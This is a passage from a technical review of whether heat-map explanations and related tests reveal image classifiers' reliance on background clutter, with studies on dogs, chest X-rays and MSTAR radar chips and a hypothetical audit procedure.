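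They tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied them as concepts, but detected the blur poorly. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the network's answer. They reveal a tag only if the user picks a test image with a tag and notices that the top-ranked training images have one too.

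Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed network, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median rating of the spurious networks.

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
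| None, only the predictions | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious networks. Even without a warning, heat maps lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, while people who saw heat maps of a normal network gave it a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and these people were looking at dogs, which they could recognise for themselves.

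### Can a program see more than a person?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures were at fault. They built two sets of artificial heat maps for a network with a planted stripe, one ideal and one pure noise. On the cause-for-concern measure, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996. On the known-signal measure, the noise scored 0.965, where a perfect score is 1. These scores alone would not show that the noise maps were useless.

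The noise result is odd, because Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.001 for two random images. A setting of the index could explain the difference. For two unrelated noise maps with the same average and a variance of *σ*², it comes to about

*C* / (2*σ*² + *C*), with *C* = (0.03*R*)²,

where *R* is the range of values that the user tells the program to expect. For noise spread evenly between 0 and 1, *σ*² is 1/12. With *R* = 1 the similarity is 0.005, but with *R* = 255, the usual range for image files, it is 0.997. If this is what happened, the fault lies in the setting rather than in the measure, but a reader can't tell from a published similarity value which setting produced it.

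Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the human viewer with a second network. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks and generated explanations from all of them. The second network learned to identify explanations from spurious networks, using 70 networks of each kind. Its accuracy on the remaining 60 is the score. An explanation that contains no information about the shortcut scores 50%, and pure noise scored about that.

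They tested this on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image as the artefact. Integrated gradients scored 80% for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise on dSprites, and 99% or more for all three on 3dshapes. On 3dshapes, the second network succeeded even with images that had no artefact and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see nothing suspicious in those maps.

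Heat maps can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut that people can't see, even when the shortcut is as diffuse as noise. But the shortcut was unknown only in a limited sense, because the second network had learned from 70 examples of networks with exactly that artefact. Doing the same for MSTAR would require dozens of networks known not to use the grass, and anyone able to train those would already know about the problem. A stricter test would train the second network on networks with one kind of artefact and test it on networks with another.

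### Six methods on chest X-rays

Because earlier work had disagreed about whether explanations expose shortcuts, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, compared a wider range of methods on one task, recognising an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area along the bottom of the image. The artefact appeared in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the images with the disease, and in the same proportion of the test images. Performance rose with this proportion and was almost perfect at 100%.

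They measured how many of the artefact's pixels were in the top 10% of the map's values, and how much the map changed when they added or removed the artefact. Both measures used only images for which the artefact changed the network's answer, so a correct explanation had to include the artefact.

Of the five methods that work on any trained network, SHAP did best. It was excellent at finding the tag, which is small enough for a single superpixel to cover, but had difficulty finding the thin vertical lines. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation did poorly, and Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network used the artefact. Attri-Net, a network designed to use its own explanations in its decisions, had the most balanced results.

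*Attri-Net* (2024) describes a network trained on X-rays with a planted tag. The words "CXR-ROOM1" are legible in the network's general explanation for an enlarged heart, so a viewer can tell that something is wrong without being warned. If a radar network relied on damp grass, the shortcut would be harder to recognize because the explanation would contain no text.

The 10% rule would also fail for grass. Clutter covers about 90% of an MSTAR chip, so the top 10% of pixels can include at most a ninth of the clutter. Even a perfect map of a network that used only clutter would score no higher than 0.11 out of 1.

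Choices like this can change how a method is judged. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, examined them systematically for scores that compare a heat map with a marked region. They represented the same object as a filled shape, an outline, a box or a point, and scored the maps using either all their values or only the highest ones. Switching between these two ways of scoring changed which representation suited a method best for a quarter of the methods on brain scans and three quarters on chest scans. On the chest scans, the rankings from the two ways of scoring tended to run in opposite directions. The researchers planted no shortcuts, and they stress that even a high score doesn't show that a map is faithful to the network.

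### Maps from scrambled networks

An easier check doesn't require planting a shortcut. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), an earlier paper by Adebayo and others, replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and from its combination with Grad-CAM stayed the same however much of the network was random.

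The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes these two methods as essentially edge detectors. That fits the results of the 2022 study, in which Guided Backpropagation had both the best known-signal values for the text tag and the worst false alarms. Letters have sharp edges, so an edge detector marks the tag whether or not the network uses it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) designed tasks on which guided and ordinary backpropagation did equally well in a modified version of the check, so a method's failure may be partly due to the task.

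A method that fails the check can't be trusted to explain what a network has learned, but passing is only weak evidence in a method's favor. CS-CAM passed on MSTAR, but a network that uses the vehicle and one that uses the grass both differ from a scrambled network, so passing doesn't distinguish between them. The check is also hard to interpret for methods that multiply the map by the chip, because the bright vehicle remains visible in the result.

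### What the impossibility theorem proves

These tests all concern particular networks, and other methods might do better. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on integrated gradients, SHAP and every other attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness, described earlier. The second is that if the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

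The user wants to know whether the output responds when a feature, such as the brightness of the clutter in a radar chip, changes somewhat from its present value. The table shows the scores of three invented networks as the clutter gets brighter. The chip's clutter has a brightness of 0.2, and the reference is black.

| Network | 0 (reference) | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 (chip) | 0.25 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
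| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.75 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |

With a single feature, completeness means that the attribution equals the score at 0.2 minus the score at 0. Networks A and B both get 3, although a slightly darker field lowers B's score and makes no difference to A's. Network C gets 0, even though it is the most sensitive of the three. The attribution is the change in score between a black field and this one, but the user is asking what happens when the field is slightly darker or brighter.

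Bilodeau and colleagues show that such networks always exist. For any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, they can construct a network that has both. It follows that for any rule that raises an alarm on the basis of the attribution alone,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Sensitivity is the lowest probability of an alarm across networks that respond to the feature, and specificity is the lowest probability of no alarm across networks that don't. Deciding by coin toss gives 0.5 for each, and no such rule can guarantee a sum above 1.

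The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the reference must include values outside the range the user is asking about. A black reference normally meets this condition for bright grass. Second, the set of possible networks must include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that range and continue piecewise linearly outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

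The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that every attribution is wrong. Training might never produce a network like C. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, and the same paper proves that the plain gradient answers the question correctly for a small enough change. For someone who wants to know what happens when the clutter turns black, the table gives the right answer.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets to see whether real networks behave better than the worst case. On the three image datasets, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad and the gradient all did about as well as guessing. On tabular data, the three simpler methods sometimes did much better. The image experiments changed one pixel at a time, though, and a network may respond very differently when a whole region changes.

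Their alternative is to change the feature and run the network again. For one feature, the chance of catching a sensitive network with *n* random changes is

1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ,

where *ε* is the smallest change in the output that matters, *δ* is the range over which the feature varies and *L* is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs give a 92% chance and no false alarms. The cost rises steeply with the number of features. With the same values, ten pixels that vary independently take about 20,000 runs to pass 90%. Treating the brightness of the whole field as one feature would therefore be far cheaper than varying its pixels.

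*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also supports working with groups of features. It proves that when features are correlated, attributions to groups can represent some very simple functions that attributions to single features can't. Neighbouring pixels of grass are correlated, so this favours attributing one value to the whole field rather than a separate value to each pixel.

### Where and what

None of these experiments used radar images, so applying their results to SAR takes some inference. MSTAR's clutter cue is brightness and texture spread over most of the chip, so it is more like the blurred background, which the heat maps missed, than the tag. MSTAR is easier in that each class has its own patch of ground, so every chip contains its cue and a user can't pick the wrong images to explain. But it is also harder, because nobody has a network known to ignore the ground.

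Even a correct heat map shows only which pixels the network uses, not which of their properties it responds to. If the map highlights grass, the network could be responding to the grass's average brightness, its texture, the grain of the speckle or a stray echo from the vehicle, and only the echo would move with the vehicle.

A map that highlights the vehicle is just as ambiguous. Suppose a network's score is the average brightness of the vehicle minus the average brightness of the clutter, a crude version of the signal-to-clutter ratio that ignores shape. If the vehicle covers 525 pixels and the clutter about 14,700, the gradient is 1/525 at each vehicle pixel and −1/14,700 at each clutter pixel, so it is 28 times as strong on the vehicle. The map shows a bright vehicle on an almost blank field, as it would for a sound network, even though the same vehicle on darker grass would get a different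 score. The sizes of the gradients add up to 1 in each region, so the totals show that the clutter matters as much as the vehicle, but they don't show that the network is using brightness. Li and colleagues changed the brightness in the training chips and found evidence that A-ConvNet uses brightness, which no map could have shown.

People who look at X-rays or photos of dogs can often tell whether a highlighted feature makes sense. Adebayo and colleagues note that deciding whether a signal is spurious takes knowledge of the field. In radar images, untrained people can't tell MSTAR's vehicles apart, and even an expert may be unsure whether a bright spot two metres behind a tank is an echo that bounced under the hull or a wet tussock. The 200 participants did badly with images they understood, so viewers of radar heat maps would probably do no better, but that is an untested guess.

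Belloni, Li, Bauer, Peng, Jang and their colleagues didn't plant a known shortcut in their SAR studies to see whether heat maps would expose it, though others may have done so. Li and colleagues came closest by removing the brightness cue, but they didn't know how large the clutter's Shapley share should have been before or after removing it.

Planting a cue would require little more than their formula for rescaling the clutter. A researcher could make the ground 3 dB brighter for one class and train a network on the resulting chips, preferably simulated ones in which all the vehicles stand on the same ground. To test whether the network uses the cue, the researcher could brighten the ground in the other classes' test chips and count how many the network then assigns to the class trained with brighter ground. People who have not been told about the cue could then look at the heat maps to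 see whether they can find it.

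## Which experiments can confirm or refute what a heat map suggests?

Researchers can test a heat map by changing the grass around the vehicle in each chip and counting the network's mistakes. The mistakes should increase if the map highlights the grass, but not if it highlights only the vehicle.

Four checks can help test what a heat map suggests. Training a new network on backgrounds alone shows how much they reveal about the class, and training one on vehicles alone shows whether the vehicle is enough to identify it. A mask-shape control shows whether the shape of the hole or cut-out alone reveals the class. The fourth check tests the original network on changed backgrounds to see whether its answers depend on them, and is the only one that examines the network that produced the heat map.

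### Background alone and vehicle alone

In a preprint, Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small, a network pretrained on photographs, on chips with either the vehicle or the background blacked out. For MSTAR, Shaya hid the vehicle with a square 96 pixels wide, and hid the background by keeping only a 64-pixel-wide square around the vehicle. For ATRNet-STAR, where the vehicles are off-centre, both squares were 80 pixels wide and placed over the vehicle.

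He repeated part of this with SARATR-X, a network pretrained to predict hidden parts of about 180,000 SAR images. The table gives test accuracies averaged over three training runs.

| Input | MSTAR, ConvNeXt | MSTAR, SARATR-X | ATRNet-STAR, ConvNeXt | ATRNet-STAR, SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete chip | 99.1% | 99.1% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 79.2% | 63.3% | 67.5% |
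| Vehicle only | 98.5% | – | 87.3% | – |
| Position of the mask only | – | – | 5.2% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Given only the background of MSTAR images, ConvNeXt is seven times as accurate as random guessing. According to Peng and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues reached just over 40% accuracy in 2018 with a network trained on clutter that contained no target or shadow.

The vehicle alone gives 98.5%, and adding the background gains only 0.6 points. That small gain makes the background look irrelevant, even though the 73.3% reached with the background alone suggests it is a major cue. Both results can hold because the two regions largely duplicate each other's information. MSTAR comes close to being a practical case of redundancy confusing a retraining test, a possibility that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* notes Hooker and colleagues had foreseen but hadn't observed.

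*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) found that background lowers accuracy even on MSTAR's standard test. They trained VGG16 and ResNet18 with only the central 40, 64, 88 or 128 pixels visible, and accuracy fell as more background was included. They argue that background can't help because it has no meaningful connection to the vehicle, but Shaya's 73.3% result shows that it can on MSTAR. His small network trained from scratch also did slightly better on complete chips (80.6%) than on the vehicle alone (78.5%). Different training recipes may explain the conflict. A loss of accuracy wouldn't show that a network had learned a shortcut, because extra background can also hurt a network by giving it more irrelevant detail to memorise.

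### Does the mask give the answer away?

A mask can leak the class through its position as well as its outline. In an example from Rong and colleagues, a network classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right, and the position of the hole left by the mask reveals the correct class.

The control is to train a network on the masks alone. Shaya did this for ATRNet-STAR, where the square moves with the vehicle, and got 5.2%. The square's position reveals a little about the class, but far too little to explain 63.3%. MSTAR doesn't need this control because its square is fixed.

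Masks that follow a vehicle's outline need this control more. Peng and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on vehicles cut out with SARbake's masks and reached 97.3% accuracy. But making such a mask requires knowing which vehicle it is, so they call it an inappropriate prior for testing. Accuracy was 95.2% with cut-outs from an automatic segmentation method, which is better evidence that the vehicle's own returns are enough to identify it. Training a network on the SARbake silhouettes alone would show how much of the 97.3% could come from the outlines, but they don't report this test.

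A fixed square can also leak if some of the vehicle's signal lies outside it. At MSTAR's spacing of 0.2 m per pixel, the edge of the 96-pixel square is 9.6 m from the centre. In the test chips, taken at 15°, a vehicle 2.5 m high casts a 9.3 m shadow. If its highest point is at the centre of the chip, the shadow ends 0.3 m inside the square. If it has a flat roof whose far edge is 1.5 m behind the centre, the shadow ends at 10.8 m, which is 1.2 m outside the square. Some shadow tips are therefore visible in the test chips. In the training chips, taken at 17°, the flat-roofed vehicle's shadow ends at 9.7 m, only about half a pixel beyond the square. The network therefore had little opportunity to learn from the shadow tips of vehicles seen from the side, although a vehicle seen end-on may have a high point farther back and show more of its shadow.

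Shaya also hid a larger central square, 112 pixels wide, whose edges lie 11.2 m from the center. This left only a frame 8 pixels wide, but his small network still classified 39.9% of the test chips correctly. Shadow may have contributed to the 73.3% accuracy, but this result removes most of the doubt that the grass itself contains class information.

Shadow is a bigger problem on ATRNet-STAR. If its pixels are about as wide as its resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 m, the edge of the 80-pixel square is 4.8 to 6 m from the vehicle's centre. A car 1.5 m high and 1.8 m wide, seen from the side at 15°, casts a shadow that ends 6.5 m from its centre, past the edge of the square. Buses cast much longer shadows, and the longest vehicles may extend beyond the square. At 60°, a truck 3 m high casts a shadow only 1.7 m long. Comparing background-only accuracy at 15° and 60° would show how much the shadow contributes,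 but Shaya reports only the overall figure.

The random test split also affects the 63.3%. Liu and colleagues recorded every view in four polarisations, which are combinations of the directions in which the transmitted and received waves oscillate. Shaya trained on 28,800 of the 97,375 chips. If the split ignored polarisation, about 65% of the test chips show the same vehicle on the same ground from the same angle as at least one training chip. The network may therefore have recognised individual patches of ground from the training set. This is less of a concern for MSTAR's figure, because its training and test chips come from separate passes.

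### Available information and used information

A network may ignore an image's background even when the background identifies the class. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) showed this with photographs from nine classes. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone reached 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Another network, trained on photographs with randomly exchanged backgrounds, scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone. These backgrounds were just as informative, but the network had learned not to use them.

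Shaya concludes from the background-only scores that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. SARATR-X scored 5.9 points higher on MSTAR and 4.2 points higher on ATRNet-STAR, and it was ahead in every run. But both networks were given only background, so the scores show that SARATR-X can get more out of clutter. A different test is needed to find out whether it also uses more clutter than ConvNeXt when the vehicle is visible. Shaya suggests, but hasn't tested, that SARATR-X learned about terrain texture by predicting hidden parts of SAR images. He also enlarged its chips to 224 pixels, which may have helped.

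### Testing on new scenes

Testing a network on scenes it wasn't trained on comes closer to showing which parts of the image it uses. In ATRNet-STAR's second split, the training chips come from two open scenes and the test chips from three cluttered ones. The table shows Shaya's results for ConvNeXt.

| Input | Held-out chips from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
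| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Position of the mask only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

On the new scenes, the network trained on the vehicle alone beat the network trained on complete chips by 8 points, which suggests that the latter had used the background. The background-only network, which had done well in the training scenes, fell nearly to the level of the mask-position control.

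SARATR-X scored 16.8% on complete chips and 26.1% on the vehicle alone, a gap of 9.3 points. That is slightly more than ConvNeXt's 8-point gap, but results vary by almost a point between runs. So there is little evidence that, when the vehicle is visible, SARATR-X depends on the background more than ConvNeXt does.

The background could do this harm in two ways. The network may have learned to associate certain ground with certain vehicles, which is the shortcut, or it may have learned no such association and be confused by buildings and trees that never appeared in training. Shaya's comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

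Most of the loss has other causes. Accuracy fell by 74 points between the training scenes and the new ones on complete chips, and by 64 points on the vehicle alone. Partly hidden vehicles and weaker shadows in the new scenes may explain some of this. The square around the vehicle also contains a lot of ground, because the median bounding box fills only about a third of it. In the woodland, where the trees' echoes can fall on the vehicle, hiding the background raised accuracy by only 3.9 points.

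Liu and colleagues' own results on this split suggest the same thing. HDANet, which learns to suppress clutter, scored 33.6%, the best result among networks that use only the brightness of the image, while ConvNeXt scored 16.5%. In the woodland, HDANet scored 27.6% and ConvNeXt scored 4.2%. The two networks differ in much more than their treatment of clutter, so the whole gap can't be attributed to clutter suppression.

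### Swapping the clutter

Clutter swaps change the ground but not the vehicle. In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) used SARbake's masks to cut out five types of MSTAR vehicle with their shadows, then pasted them onto real MSTAR clutter, which included fields, roads, trees and buildings. One of the four networks they tested followed Heiligers and Huizing's design, for which Grad-CAM had highlighted clutter in six of ten classes.

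| Network | Original chips | Clutter swapped in test only | Clutter swapped in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMPL | 98.1% | 38.6% | 91.5% |
| ResNet18 | 99.8% | 55.2% | 97.5% |
| A-ConvNet | 99.0% | 54.2% | 94.1% |
| Heiligers and Huizing's design | 98.4% | 54.7% | 87.1% |

The drop from 98.4% to 54.7% is what we would expect from Heiligers and Huizing's heat maps, although Geng and colleagues trained the network afresh and on fewer classes. The last column shows that cutting and pasting didn't destroy the vehicles, since networks trained on swapped clutter could still recognise them, though SARbake's outlines may have helped. The middle column is harder to interpret because the original networks' errors may have come from the absence of familiar grass or from the seams and buildings.

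Xiao and colleagues controlled for the effects of editing by pasting objects onto backgrounds from other photographs of the same class, and separately onto backgrounds from random classes. Both sets contain the same traces of editing, but only the random backgrounds remove the background's cue to the object's class. A ResNet-50 scored 96.3% on the original photographs, 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. So about 6 of the 21 points lost came from the editing and 14 from the background's class. Neither Geng and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues include a same-class swap for MSTAR.

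Changing the brightness of a chip's own clutter tests a network without introducing foreign material. When Peng and colleagues made the clutter 3 dB darker, their six networks lost 24 to 63 points before the special training. Darker clutter makes a vehicle stand out more, so a network that used only the vehicle should have lost little. The losses are strong evidence that those networks used the clutter's brightness.

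Geng and colleagues found a similar effect in MSTAR's display images, where the ground is much brighter around the BRDM2 than around the 2S1 at an angle of 30°. A ResNet18 reached 97.2% on these images but only 65.3% on versions with balanced contrast. When it was trained on balanced images instead, it reached 88.5%, so the balancing hadn't made the vehicles unrecognisable.

### An audit of one classifier

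Suppose a test team receives a network that classifies ten types of vehicle with 98% accuracy. Its heat maps highlight the vehicle in nearly every chip, which suggests that the network ignores the ground. The chips match MSTAR's in size and pixel spacing, and the team has the training data. The results below are invented.

The team first trains a network of the same design on the background, with the central 96 pixels hidden. It scores 70%, so a shortcut is available and the audit continues. A score near 10% would have meant that this design can't learn the classes from the outer clutter, and the team could have ruled out that part of the chip as a source of shortcuts.

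Next, the team trains a network on the central 64 pixels alone, and it scores 97%. The original network could therefore be reaching its 98% without relying on anything outside that square. A score of 60% would have shown that the original network needs something outside the square, and the team would have had to find out whether this was shadow or grass. A mask-shape control isn't necessary, because the square is the same in every chip. It would have been necessary if the team had cut out silhouettes instead. If the bare silhouettes had then scored 90%, most of the 97% could have come from the outline alone.

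Neither result shows how the original network behaves, so the team now tests it with a region swap. It keeps the central 96 pixels of each test chip and replaces the surrounding frame, 44% of the area, with the frame from another chip. The frames contain no vehicle to erase, and the seam is in the same place on every chip. The team makes 1,000 chips with frames from the same class and 1,000 with frames from other classes. It also counts how many of the misclassified chips in the second set are assigned to the frame's class. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about one in nine would be.

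| Accuracy, same-class frame | Accuracy, other-class frame | Mistakes naming the frame's class | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | 360 of 450 | The network uses the clutter as evidence for a class, and the heat maps missed it |
| 95% | 55% | 50 of 450 | Unfamiliar combinations disturb the network, but it doesn't read the class from the frame |
| 55% | 55% | 50 of 450 | The seam does the damage, and the team has to repeat the test with a better splice |
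| 95% | 94% | 7 of 60 | The outer clutter hardly matters, as the heat maps suggested |

The team gets the result in the top row. With 1,000 chips in each set, chance would shift the 40-point gap by only three or four points. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than that because chips of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly alike, but not enough to change the conclusion. To test which property of the clutter matters, the team can darken the original frames by 3 dB. If accuracy drops about as much as it did in the swap, brightness is probably the main cue, but if it barely changes, texture is more likely.

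The result in the bottom row would have shown only that the network does not rely on the frame, since the swap leaves the grass next to the vehicle in place. Keeping just the central 64 pixels would replace more grass, but it would also bring in part of another vehicle's shadow, and the shadow could then cause mistakes.

The remaining test is to record the same vehicles on another field and run both the original network and the one trained on the vehicle alone on the new images. If the original's accuracy falls to 60% and the other's stays at 90%, the new recording confirms that the original relied on the ground. If both fall to 60%, the ground is probably not the main cause, and the team should check whether the viewing angle or the vehicles' equipment has changed. Ideally, someone outside the team keeps the labels. According to Geng and colleagues, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic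 Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020), a survey of methods tested on MSTAR, called for a benchmark with unpublished labels.
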